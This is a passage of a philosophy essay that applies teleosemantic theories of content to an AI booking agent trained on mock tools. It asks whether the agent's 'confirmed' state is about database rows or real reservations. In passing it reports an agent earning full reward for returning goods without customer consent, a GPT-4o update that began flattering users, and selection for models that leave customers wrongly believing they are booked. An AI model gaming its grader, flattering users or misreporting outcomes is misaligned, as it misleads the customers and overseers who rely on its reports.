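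In the booking agent, the producer would be whatever part of the network reacts to the word "confirmed", and the consumer would be whatever part stops the tool calls and writes the report. In training, stopping served its function when the table contained the right row.

Papineau's general formula in *Teleosemantics* (2016) is that if a system responds to a state with behaviour that serves some end, the state represents the condition that ensures the behaviour achieves that end. This is the belief principle with a biological purpose in place of a desire. In creatures that have desires, Papineau applies the same idea to the desires first. A desire is for the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing, and beliefs get their contents from the desires they serve.

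Most behaviour has a long chain of effects, so the formula needs a way to choose one of them as the end. Drinking puts water into the body, which keeps the animal alive, which allows it to have offspring. Papineau selects the most immediate effect that a component is supposed to have when we treat it as a single part of the larger system, and calls this its *specific function*. A desire for water has performed its specific function once the water is in the body, even if the stomach then malfunctions. By the same reasoning, state D has performed its own once the row is in the table, even if the grader then crashes and gives no reward. The end is therefore the row and not the reward, which is less strained than treating the model, the grader and the update algorithm as one organism whose end is a reward of 1.

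### Content from what a state indicates

Dretske starts with what happens before the behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at the pellet, finds it palatable, and gradually comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The case meets three conditions:

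- An internal state correlates with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly *because* the state correlates with that feature.

The last condition is the important one, because if the visual state had correlated with gravel, pecking would not have been rewarding and the bird would not have learned to do it. Through learning, the state comes to cause pecking because of what it indicates, and for Dretske this is how it comes to represent red pellets.

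State B also seems to meet the conditions. It occurs after the tool returns "confirmed", which in the sandbox correlates with a row in the table. Training strengthens the link between state B and stopping because stopping then tends to earn the reward. If the tool had returned "confirmed" at random, stopping on that word would have scored no better than stopping at any other time, and training would not have strengthened the link.

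Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, extends this approach to systems in which many internal states work together. He also drops Dretske's assumption that the correlation exists before the learning begins, since the two can develop together, as they do in an artificial neural network. An outcome is one of a system's *task functions* if it meets two requirements:

- The outcome is *robust*, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
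- The outcome is *stabilised*, meaning that producing it has contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems, to the system's own disposition to produce it through learning, or to an organism's survival.

(Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation, but Shea sets it aside because such functions depend on the designer's mind.)

Getting the right row into the table probably qualifies as a task function. A competent agent does this robustly, for different guests, dates and budgets, and even after a tool has rejected a payment method, whereas an agent that had memorised one booking would not. Learning also stabilises the outcome. Shea counts only direct contributions, so when a macaque learns to reach for a grape, getting the grape is a task function but moving the arm is not. Likewise, the booking call contributes to learning only by producing the row.

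The row doesn't have to be useful outside the sandbox. Shea considers a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres. Pressing the lever doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce, but the rat still acquires a new task function. Shea regards this as a marginal case compared with finding food, which is rewarding, keeps the animal alive and has been the target of natural selection. A mock booking is marginal in the same way, so an account of its content may explain less.

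Shea then derives content from correlation. A state carries information about a condition if the condition is more likely, or less likely, when the state occurs than it is in general:

P(condition | state) ≠ P(condition)

In the worked example, three of the eight attempts ended with the right row in the table, and two more ended with a wrong or duplicate booking. If the message was "confirmed" in all five and all five ended in state B, the probability of the right row rises from 3/8 across all attempts to 3/5 given state B. But state B also correlates with the message, the activity of the server's processor and much else. Shea picks out the correlation that explains, without relying on a further correlation, how the system performs its task functions. He calls this *unmediated explanatory information*.

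### Whether the agent's functions are its own

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning gives a system functions through its own history, and in the right circumstances gives the whole system goals as well. If so, a trained agent differs from a thermostat, which has the function of keeping a room warm only because somebody wanted a warm room.

Butlin compares two systems, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories from labelled examples. After training, a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas causes the output "panda", and training preserved this link because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although Butlin thinks it is not an agent. DQN learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward. A move that scores nothing can put the player in a position to score later,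 and DQN's learning rule passes some of the credit for later points back to the earlier move. DQN thus comes to make moves because of what they make possible. AlexNet can't learn to do this, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

Butlin counts a system as an agent if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs, and if that learning was sensitive to how its outputs contribute to reward over a whole episode by changing its later inputs. The booking agent appears to qualify, because searching the table of rooms earns no reward by itself but returns information the agent needs for the booking call. The training method credits a whole attempt rather than each step. That shouldn't matter, since Butlin accepts a similar method, Monte Carlo control, which values an action by the average total reward that followed it.

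Butlin also holds that a system remains an agent after its developers freeze it, because its outputs still result from its earlier learning. He excludes language models that have only learned to predict the next word, since their predictions during training didn't affect the text they saw next. He also excludes systems that learn by supervised training to copy another agent's choices, which seems to rule out the smaller Microsoft model that imitated a stronger model's successful runs. That model's internal states could still have selected functions, so the question about content would still arise.

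Butlin's paper is about agency rather than representation. It supports the view that the booking agent has its own functions and goals. But the goal it supports attributing to the agent is getting more reward, which a system can pursue without representing hotels.

### The argument against real-world content

These theories provide the premises for an argument that training on mock tools cannot give an agent content about real bookings:

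1. A state's content is the condition that explains why acting on it succeeded while selection or learning was shaping it.
2. Training shaped state B in episodes with mock tools.
3. Rows in a database explained success in those episodes, and hotel reservations did not.
4. Therefore, state B is at most about rows.

The conclusion includes "at most" because state B could also be about the message alone, or have no content. Premise 1 is the historical reading itself, which defenders of the dispositional reading reject. Premise 2 is true of the reinforcement learning, but the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, which may also have shaped state B.

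Premise 3 combines two claims. The first is that real hotels don't help explain the agent's success in training. This is true, because closing every hotel in the city would have left all the rewards unchanged. The second is that "a row in this database" is the best description of what does explain that success. This claim is less secure, because a more general description, such as "a booking in whatever system the tool addresses", fits the same episodes and could also fit a real reservation.

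A state's history can give it a general content even if that history didn't include every kind of case the content covers. For example, a frog could be right that there is a fly in front of it even if none of its ancestors met a fly of that species. The argument therefore depends on how generally past success should be described, which philosophers have long debated in the case of frogs.

### What the frog's state represents

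Frogs dart out their tongues at small, dark, moving things, many of which are flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked us to suppose that in a frog's surroundings all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Selection for catching flies is then also selection for catching small, dark, moving things, so the frog's history doesn't seem to determine which of these its internal state represents. If someone flicks a pellet past the frog and the state is about flies, the frog has made a mistake, but if the state is about small, dark, moving things, the frog is right but unlucky.

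Neander bases content on what a perceptual system was selected to respond to, and she thinks a frog's visual system represents small, dark, moving things. The system could never detect whether something was nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Millikan thinks it represents frog food, because that is the condition under which the frog's response succeeded. Catching small, dark, moving things helped frogs to survive only when those things fed them.

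Shea thinks the content of the frog's state is roughly "fly". A correlation with flies explains the frog's success directly, whereas a correlation with little black things explains it only if we add that little black things tend to be nutritious. He accepts that the content is indeterminate between "flying insect" and "flying nutritious object", because a frog is too simple for anything to settle the difference. Papineau once held that the states of such simple creatures have indeterminate content, but he has since abandoned that view.

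### This database or whatever system the tool addresses

The frog dispute mixes two questions: how distant the thing represented is, and how general the content is. For state B, most of the theories agree on the first. On Shea's test, state B is about the row, because a correlation with the message explains the agent's success only given the further fact that the message corresponds to a row. Neander offered her theory for perception, but extending it to state B gives a similar result. When a system responds to a distant thing by responding to a nearer one, she takes the state to be about the distant thing, and the agent responded to the row by responding to the message.

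They differ more over generality. Neander's principle gives the frog a modest content, but it supports a general content for the agent. If the agent was never trained to distinguish a practice table from a live one, training can't have selected it for responding to practice tables in particular. State B would then mean something like "the tool has recorded the booking", which applies equally to live and mock tools.

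Millikan's theory is more favourable to the argument. It describes the content in terms of what the consumer needed, which for the frog is food. In the sandbox, stopping worked when the table matched the target prepared by the task's author. One could say more generously that stopping worked when the agent had done what the customer asked, but the table can match the target even when the agent hasn't. In Yao and colleagues' example, an agent earns the full reward for returning goods without the customer's explicit consent. If state B represents whatever made stopping successful, and only a match with the target did, B may not represent a real reservation.

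Papineau's formula doesn't determine whether state B is about a table row or a booking. It makes state B about the condition that lets stopping achieve its end, and that end could be described as "a row in this table" or "a booking". We can use the specific function to identify the end as the row rather than the reward, but not to decide how to describe the row.

On Dretske's and Shea's theories, the answer may depend on how varied the training was. Dretske worried that a state that indicates something distant will also indicate whatever signal carries information about it. His answer was that a creature able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing represents that thing, because there is no fixed list of signals that the state could represent instead. Philosophers disagree about whether this works. An agent that learns to recognise a successful booking from a confirmation,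 a reservation number or a later search of the records would be in a similar position. If its bookings also go into many different databases, what it learns no longer depends on one table.

Shea reasons similarly about animals that choose the larger of two collections of objects. The internal state that guides the choice correlates with the number of objects and, to some extent, with their total surface area. Shea concludes that the state represents number, because number explains the animal's success across many sorts of objects. An agent trained on one airline's database might therefore have a state that is indeterminate between "a row in this table" and "a booking in the system addressed". If the same agent had trained across the 6,800 environments that Castellani and colleagues released, no single table could explain all its successes. More varied simulations could thus change what the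 agent's states are about, even if none of them involved real bookings.

Even the narrow description has to be more general than it sounds. In Abdelaziz and colleagues' setup, each attempt gets a private copy of the data, so the successful attempts use separate tables. A defender of the argument has to say that state B is about a row in any copy of the training database and explain why its content is limited to those copies.

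A related puzzle about frogs suggests that it doesn't. Every fly an ancestral frog caught was within the region of space and time that could affect that frog, but it would be odd to include this restriction in what the frog represents. Shea leaves it out because causal explanations don't usually mention such restrictions. "In a training database" could be a restriction of the same sort, since it was true of every successful episode but adds nothing to the explanation.

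The two cases differ, though. A fly from elsewhere would feed the frog just as well, but a row in some other database would have earned no reward, because the grader would not have found it. Being in the training database therefore helps explain the agent's success. The best reply uses Papineau's cut-off. The frog's prey-catching has done its job once the frog is fed, so a fly is still food for a sterile frog, even though eating it can't contribute to further selection. Similarly, the agent's task is complete once the booking is recorded, before the grader checks it. This favours the general description, but only slightly, because a fly feeds a frog through its own chemistry, whereas a row earned a reward only because someone wrote a program to look for it.

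The general description must also meet one of Shea's conditions on useful correlations, that they hold for a single reason throughout. Suppose a certain shade of green indicates harmful bacteria on meat and happens to indicate a plant toxin on leaves. Someone who learns from bad meat to avoid the leaves gets the right result by accident, because the two correlations have different explanations. If a mock tool is a program that returns "confirmed" after recording a booking, and the live service works the same way, the correlation plausibly holds for the same reason in both. But if a language model simulates the tool and writes "confirmed" because a real service would probably return that, the reason is different. The case for a general content is therefore stronger when the mock tool works like the service it imitates.

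### From records to rooms

The general description still covers only records. A live booking system and a practice database can both store a guest's name and dates, and such records, rather than any hotel's commitment to keep a room free, explained the agent's success in training. So premise 3 is wrong if a "reservation" is an entry in a booking system, since a live entry can be the same sort of thing as a training row, but right if a reservation is a hotel's commitment to a guest.

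State B might still be about rooms, because on some historical theories a state can represent something that the creature can't detect. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which enjoy the sight of red. Every morning they climb a hill to see the rising sun, and so avoid the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley below. The kimu couldn't recognise a snorf even up close. Pietroski thinks they represent only redness, and Neander's theory implies the same. Millikan and Shea accept that the kimu represent a place free of snorfs, because avoiding snorfs is what made climbing the hill useful.

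The kimu case doesn't show that the booking agent has content about real hotels. Snorfs ate the kimu that stayed in the valley, so they affected which kimu survived, even if today's kimu have never met one. No real hotel affected which of the agent's attempts earned a reward. Even the most permissive theories of content about undetectable things require those things to have made a difference in the past.

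### What recorded real data add

Read tools look more promising, because recordings like those of Cheng and colleagues bring real facts into training. For example, an agent might read the recorded price of a rental car, enter a state that represents that price, and use the reply to choose its next call.

The recording still explains the agent's success more directly than the offer does. If the rental company doubled its price the day after the recording, every reward would stay the same. Changing the recording could alter the rewards, since the agent's calls have to match the stored sequence. On Shea's test, a correlation with the real offer explains success only through the recording, so real data alone don't make the agent's state about the offer. Real data would better support content about the offer if the grader checked the agent's answer against the company's current price.

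The recording correlates the agent's state with something outside the training system. That correlation can carry over to live use, since the live reply, like the recorded one, lists a hotel in a particular city because the hotel is there. A mock write provides no such connection. A historical theorist could reasonably say that an agent trained on the recording represents what the service lists about a real hotel, at least for facts that rarely change.

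Prices are a harder case because, on Dretske's definition, a state can indicate only what is actually the case, so a reply that is six months out of date doesn't indicate today's price. It may still indicate the price on the day it was recorded, but that doesn't help the agent when a customer wants a car now. In Microsoft's holiday-rental world, an agent's state about a flat's amenities could therefore be about the real flat, while its state about having booked the flat would be about only a record.

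### Successful bookings from mistaken states

The strongest objection to the argument is that, if state B is about rows in the training database, a deployed agent is mistaken each time it successfully books a real room. It could be mistaken thousands of times a day without anybody having reason to complain.

The result is worse for success semantics than for most theories of content, because success semantics is supposed to connect true beliefs with successful actions. According to Shea, the usual pattern is that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. On the narrow reading, the deployed agent reverses this pattern, since it succeeds whenever it misrepresents in this way. Calling its state false would then not help us predict what the agent will do or whether its customers will be satisfied.

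A historical theorist could accept this result, since Papineau points out that false beliefs sometimes lead to success. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. It quenches its thirst by luck, even though its belief about the stream was false. The booking agent, however, succeeds with one customer after another because developers built the mock tool to accept the same calls as the live one, so its success isn't luck. If the monkey found a pool on every trip because somebody had put one there, we would start to doubt that its belief was about the stream.

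Papineau also argues that a signal can be false most of the time without losing its content. If vervet monkeys gave their eagle alarm at the slightest provocation, so that most alarms were responses to clouds or aeroplanes, the alarm would still mean "eagle", because looking up is useful only when there is an eagle. But a false alarm brings the monkeys no benefit. The agent's case is difficult because its supposedly false reports accompany exactly the outcome that its customers want, not because they are frequent.

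One could also argue that deployment gives state B a new function. Recent selection can replace an older function, as it did when penguins' ancestors stopped flying and their wings became flippers. On Shea's theory, an organism can also acquire functions quickly, through what it learns or what keeps it alive. But an agent with frozen weights no longer learns from its bookings, and only organisms can acquire functions through survival on Shea's theory. A company may keep the agent in service because its customers get their rooms, but that is selection by people after training has ended, and it would take a separate argument to show that this gives state B a function.

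The best reply is to keep the historical reading and drop the narrow description of success. If state B is about a booking in whatever system the tool addresses, it can be correct both in the sandbox and with a live service. The agent needs no new history at deployment, because the same general condition explained its success in training. The theorist can still explain failures, since state B is mistaken whenever a tool returns "confirmed" without recording anything.

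This reply requires giving up the conclusion that state B is only about training rows. It also counts the agent as right when a hotel records the reservation but has already sold all its rooms. That may be acceptable, because a human clerk who says "you're booked" isn't usually claiming that the hotel hasn't oversold. But if state B is supposed to represent that a bed will be waiting for the customer, its history of simulated bookings doesn't give it that content on either description.

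## Sources of real-world content outside the simulated reward

The simulated reward does not connect a booking agent's state B to real hotels, but any of several other things might. Before the developer trains the agent on mock tools, the underlying model has learned to predict a great deal of human writing, and it has usually been trained further on people's judgements of its answers. Later, the developer may choose between versions of the agent by how they do with real customers, or keep training it on live bookings. People also want the agent for a purpose, whatever its training rewarded.

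### Training on judgements of truth

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a language model can have real-world content before it uses a tool. On their account, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have favoured the state because it carries that information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. People write about hotels partly because of what happens to them in hotels, so a model trained on their writing has an indirect connection to hotels. An indirect connection is enough for people to think about something. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can still think about it.

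The second condition is harder, because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and success at that depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for further tasks that a model performs *by* predicting tokens. Their clearest example is *preference tuning*, in which people compare two answers and an algorithm makes the preferred one more likely. They imagine judges who prefer whichever answer is more truthful, and a method called Direct Preference Optimization, which minimises this quantity for each pair:

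loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

An answer's gain is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under a reference copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start both gains are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, after many training updates, some internal states persist because they help the model give true answers, and so they acquire the function of tracking facts.

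They add that this holds only in domains where the tuning emphasised accuracy, which is a serious limit for state B. A judge can look up the capital of Australia, but a judge reading a transcript in which an agent reports a booking will usually see the same "confirmed" that the agent saw, and can't tell whether the hotel has a record of it. Preference tuning might therefore give the model content about what a reservation is, without content about whether a particular reservation went through.

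### Facts or the judges' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges even the favourable cases. It argues that a pretrained model's internal features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these features toward the beliefs people express in text and ratings.

The formula above shows why someone might think so, since truth affects it only through the label that records which answer the judge preferred. If the judges wrongly believe that a hotel accepts dogs, the update favours the answer that it does, and the update stays the same if the hotel then starts accepting them. Shea's test looks for the correlation that explains success most directly, and here the judges' beliefs explain it more directly than the facts do. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*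 (2024) defends a similar view on different grounds. It holds that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

However, reinforcement is indirect in animals too. Butlin's bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good, and it would learn just as well if they had the same taste but no nutritional value. Few people conclude that the bird's visual state is about taste. Its eyes respond to the pellet before it tastes anything, and because of that response, learning strengthens the link between seeing the pellet and pecking. Likewise, a language model might get information about a hotel's policy from the hotel's web page while a judge checks the policy independently, so that both respond to the same fact. If different judges make different mistakes, the fact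 is also what most of the rewarded answers have in common.

This defence works best where judges check things for themselves and fails where they share an error. Even when they do, a state about people's beliefs about hotels would be about something outside the sandbox. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without having states directed at it. If that is right, an agent's skill at booking real rooms is weak evidence that state B is about rooms.

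### What text prediction might teach

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes supply real-world content. Many different sentences can describe the same situation, so a model can predict more text with fewer parameters by tracking the situation than by memorising each sentence. Training would then favour states that track situations.

Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its internal activity that encode whether a square is empty, holds the current player's disc or holds the opponent's. When they altered the activity so that a disc changed sides, the model's predictions changed in ways that fitted the altered board. *Can structural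 correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between a model's internal states and some part of the world isn't enough for content. The intervention matters because it showed that the model also uses the match.

Most of the games in the Othello-GPT research were random sequences of legal moves generated by a program, so there was no physical board to track. They were still games of Othello, so the research is evidence that prediction can produce states about something behind the text. But a booking inside a program isn't a hotel's commitment to a guest, so the research doesn't help us decide whether an agent's states are about such a commitment or about a record in some system.

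Some stories about hotels describe a case that a working mock tool leaves out, in which a guest receives a confirmation but arrives to find that the hotel has no record of her. A model will predict such stories better if it tracks what the guest has been told separately from what the hotel has done. Text could therefore teach the difference between receiving a confirmation and having a room, which ordinary simulated episodes never test. But travel writing follows much looser rules than Othello, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction to yield this kind of content only in limited domains.

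### Whether a small amount of training can make the difference

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, rejects both arguments. Against the argument from prediction, he imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. A model trained on it would presumably predict it well and write convincing new text, even though its states would have nothing to be about. The example shows that good prediction doesn't prove content, but it leaves open whether a model of our texts has content, because our texts, unlike those in the artificial language, describe situations that a model could track.

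Grindrod objects that it would be odd for a comparatively minor procedure like preference tuning to make the difference between having content and lacking it. Pretraining is responsible for most of what makes language models impressive. GPT-3, for example, improved on earlier fine-tuned models at a range of language tasks before it was fine-tuned at all.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that he confuses how well a system performs with whether its states have content. Simple organisms can have states with content, while a complicated system can produce impressive output without any. How much a procedure improves performance is therefore irrelevant to whether it gives a state a function connected to the world.

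The reply seems right, but it also gives a reason to doubt that an agent's inherited content will survive simulated training. If a little training can give a state its content, a little more training on mock bookings may be able to change it.

Grindrod's own view avoids the problem, at least for what the agent tells customers. He thinks a model's words can be meaningful even if its internal states are not, because the words belong to a language people already use. "Your room is booked" could then be a false statement about a hotel even if the state that produced it was about a row in a table. That would explain why the customer has a right to complain, but it doesn't help determine the content of state B.

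### Whether "booked" keeps an inherited content

Suppose pretraining left the model with a state about hotel reservations, and simulated reward then taught the agent to enter this state on reading "confirmed" and to stop. The agent's training would be similar to that of a new receptionist who practises on a dummy booking system with no real guests, and whose trainer praises her for filling in the right boxes. We wouldn't say that a week of this practice had turned her concept of a booking into a concept of dummy records.

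*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides some evidence that later training can change how a model uses a representation while leaving the representation mostly alone. The study compared six language models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. One task was to judge whether a German text had a human or an AI author. Linear *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts backwards. Post-training lowered the answers' d′, a measure of how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart, by 0.34 on average.

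Another task was to judge whether statements, some of them containing a negation, were true. The probes scored at or near the maximum in every model. Several of the original models failed to use this information in their answers, but did use it after post-training. In both tasks, from about the middle layers onward, post-training mainly changed the activity after the text in question, where a model works toward its answer, and had less effect on the activity for the text itself.

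If simulated tool training works in the same way, an agent's state about reservations could survive the training but affect its behaviour by a new route. However, Laubrock didn't study reinforcement learning on mock tools, and a probe shows only that activity carries information, which isn't enough for content on the historical reading. Laubrock also found that small amounts of training can have large and uneven effects. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers about newspaper and textbook passages but inverted those about chat messages.

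Later training can also change content the model learned earlier. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning updates the same parameters that encode a model's knowledge, so it doesn't leave that knowledge untouched beneath a removable layer. Laubrock's results are consistent with this. In the two models whose developers had saved versions from each training stage, the weights responsible for the change in authorship judgements were in the early layers.

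The receptionist keeps her concept because she also uses it outside the dummy system. She books her own holidays and knows what a guest will say if the room has gone. She treats the dummy system as practice, which also keeps her from falsely believing that the dummy guests have rooms. The pattern of activity behind state B might have a similar range of uses. If it is also active when the model reads about a traveller with a reservation, and guides the model's answers about what a hotel owes her, it probably has a history outside the sandbox. If reinforcement learning has instead built a separate pattern that follows "confirmed" and only stops the tool calls, that pattern's history lies entirely within the simulation.

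An intervention like the one on Othello-GPT could help to tell these apart. Researchers could find the activity that distinguishes reservations from lost bookings in ordinary stories, alter it in the agent while leaving the word "confirmed" in place, and see whether the agent kept trying to book. If it did, state B would depend on what the model had learned from text about reservations.

The result might fit neither description. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of such systems may not match human concepts at all, because their training is so unlike ours. State B could track a condition we have no word for, which combines a room, a record and the end of the task.

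### Choosing between trained models

Developers also shape an agent by deciding which version to keep. Suppose a travel company tests two versions on 1,000 live bookings each. In 30 of each thousand, the booking service returns "confirmed" but the hotel receives nothing. One version stops at "confirmed" and leaves 30 guests without rooms. The other checks each reservation with the hotel before it reports, retries if necessary, and leaves two guests without rooms. The company keeps the second version and copies it onto all its servers.

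In the version that survives, state B follows a successful lookup. The company's agents now have that kind of state B rather than the other because it correlated with hotels really holding rooms. Garson and Papineau would count this as selection, but Neander, who requires natural selection, would not. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that AI systems undergo selection through design choices at least as much as other artefacts do.

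One could object that the company's choice explains which agent is in service but not why the agent works as it does. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a classroom that admits only children who can read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not how any of the children learned. Similarly, the simulated training produced state B, and the trial only passed an agent that already had it.

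However, the same objection would imply that hearts don't have the function of pumping, since mutations produce new traits in animals and natural selection only filters them. If a historical theorist accepts that selection gives hearts a function, it is hard to see why the origin of state B should count against selection giving it one here.

A more damaging problem is that the company chooses whole models. If both versions had stopped at "confirmed" and the company had chosen one because it was better at finding cheap rooms, state B would have been kept without affecting the choice. Selection gives state B a function only if a difference in that state helps to explain which model was chosen, and choosing between a few candidates will rarely isolate one state among so many. The result also depends on what the company measures. If it counts complaints in the first hour, it selects models that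 leave customers believing they have rooms, whether or not they do.

Choosing among trained models can count as selection for real outcomes, but only when the test uses live services, checks the outcome itself and compares versions that differ in the relevant state. Choosing by score on another mock booking test adds more simulated history. When the conditions do hold, the trial doesn't change the winning model's weights, but oddly, the copies the company makes afterwards have a function that the original lacked.

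### Training that continues on real use

A developer can also send the results of real use back into the weights, and companies have done so. In September 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor described training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, putting out a new version and collecting data for the next update within about two hours. In their illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

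0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best to speak up only when p is above a quarter. An accepted suggestion changes an actual file in somebody's project. This is reinforcement from a real outcome, although acceptance doesn't guarantee that the code works.

OpenAI reported in May 2025 that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people, and it thought the new reward might have contributed. The ratings came from real users, but they depended on whether those users were pleased. A hotel-booking agent trained on ratings given at the time of booking would have the same problem, because a customer who reads that her room is booked is pleased whether or not the hotel has a record of it. If the reward were instead based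 on her rating after check-in, it would depend on whether she got the room.

If a developer did train the agent on completed stays, state B would have a mixed history of thousands of mock bookings followed by some real ones. In a 1994 paper, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function is whatever effect explains its *recent* maintenance under selection. He wanted to allow for traits that first spread for one reason and persist for another. On this view, state B could come to be about rooms once training on completed stays maintained it, even if mock bookings had produced it.

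The theory doesn't say how many updates count as recent, and perhaps it shouldn't. The important question is whether real stays now make a difference. If the live reward always agrees with what the agent learned in the sandbox, it may hardly change the weights behind state B. It would still count as maintaining them if it would have corrected a drift, but that claim is counterfactual and fits awkwardly in a theory about the past.

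In 1988 Tyler Burge discussed a similar change of content in people. He considered someone who is moved, without noticing, from Earth to a twin planet where a different liquid looks and tastes like water. On his first day there, he thinks "that's water" and is wrong. If he stays for years, drinking the new liquid and talking to the locals, his word "water" and the thoughts he expresses with it come to be about that liquid. These *slow switching* cases suggest that an agent could have thoughts about practice records when it starts its first live booking, and thoughts about rooms after enough contact with hotels.

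Paul Boghossian showed that, partway through this process, a thinker can use one word for two different things without noticing. In his example from the early 1990s, a man called Peter remembers seeing the singer Pavarotti on Earth and later hears Pavarotti's double on the twin planet. Peter reasons about the two as one person. His argument looks valid to him, but the name refers to different men in different premises. A booking agent could make the same mistake. It might have learned in the sandbox that a confirmed booking never disappears, and then conclude that a confirmed booking at a real hotel can't disappear either. If "booking" means a practice record in the first thought and a hotel's commitment in the second, the error is more than a false generalisation, because the premise and conclusion are about different things, and nothing in the agent's reasoning would reveal this.

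### What frozen weights rule out

None of this gradual change can happen once a developer freezes the weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a close parallel, the robot system SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. Nobody retrains the language model on whether the robot succeeds. They conclude that connecting the model to the robot does not change what the model refers to. By the same reasoning, connecting a frozen agent to a live booking service gives its states no new content, however many rooms it books.

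Burge's slow-switching cases give some reason to doubt this conclusion. A traveller who moves to a place where a familiar word names a different liquid can come to mean that liquid through long, normal involvement with it, even without a physical change in his brain that only the new liquid could produce. A deployed agent is likewise constantly involved with hotels. But the traveller also forms memories of the new liquid that shape how he goes on using the word, while live bookings leave no such traces in frozen weights. The similarity is therefore weak unless another part of the system keeps a record of the bookings.

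An agent's memory might supply content about real-world outcomes even if simulated training does not. Many agents store notes between conversations, and a note such as "this hotel loses weekend bookings, so telephone to check" could survive because acting on it got guests into rooms. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such systems belongs to the model or to the larger arrangement of model, memory and tools, and suggest that different parts might get content from different histories. Notes kept because they worked could therefore be about real hotels even if the states in the model's weights are not.

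An agent can also change within a single conversation. A model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that it may do this by a kind of internal optimisation. If a customer writes back twice to say that the hotel has no record of the booking, the agent may start to treat "confirmed" as insufficient. Its activity for the rest of that conversation would then depend on feedback about a real hotel. It is doubtful that such a short adjustment counts as selection, and it ends with the conversation unless the agent saves it.

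### Purposes instead of training history

Perhaps the agent's past matters less than what people use it for. A 2026 conference proposal, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts. It says that a system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if its training rewarded only token prediction. A booking agent would have the function of booking real rooms, though it has practised only on a table.

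The proposal adds a second definition for the system's components, such as state B. A component has the function of doing something if doing it contributes to the system's deployment function. State B helps the agent book rooms by carrying the information that a booking has succeeded. Carrying that information is therefore its function, so state B represents that a booking has succeeded.

In 2024, Clint Hurshman doubted that components of opaque neural networks can have functions that come from people's intentions. Engineers don't write these components and usually don't know what they do, so it is hard to see how engineers could intend the components to do anything. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* responds with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The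 Romans didn't know this. According to the proposal, the minerals still had the function of forming those structures, because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. State B can have a function in the same way, even if the developer doesn't know it exists.

The proposal judges theories of function by three criteria:

- *Normativity:* the theory must distinguish a component that malfunctions from one that merely does something else.
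- *Misrepresentation:* a component whose job is to carry information about some condition must be able to get it wrong.
- *Explanatory relevance:* the functions must help to explain what researchers who study a model's internal states want to explain, mainly its successes and failures in current use.

It argues that theories based on training history can meet the first two but not the third. State B shows why this is appealing. If a live service returns "confirmed" and the hotel has no record, the company wants to know that the agent got something wrong, and cares little whether the agent would have earned a reward in the sandbox.

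Training history can also help explain failures. An agent that trusts every "confirmed" may do so because its mock tool never sent a false one, and a developer who knew this would know what to fix. A defender of deployment functions can agree that the history explains how the fault arose, and add that the current purpose explains why it is a fault. Using both explanations seems sensible, but it makes the third criterion a stronger reason to keep both kinds of function than to give one up.

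The Roman concrete example also may not show that purposes alone can give something a function. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because old piers made from it were still standing, the minerals' effect helps explain why later batches contained them, so the minerals have a selected function too. A better test would be the first batch ever poured, or an agent's first day with a live tool.

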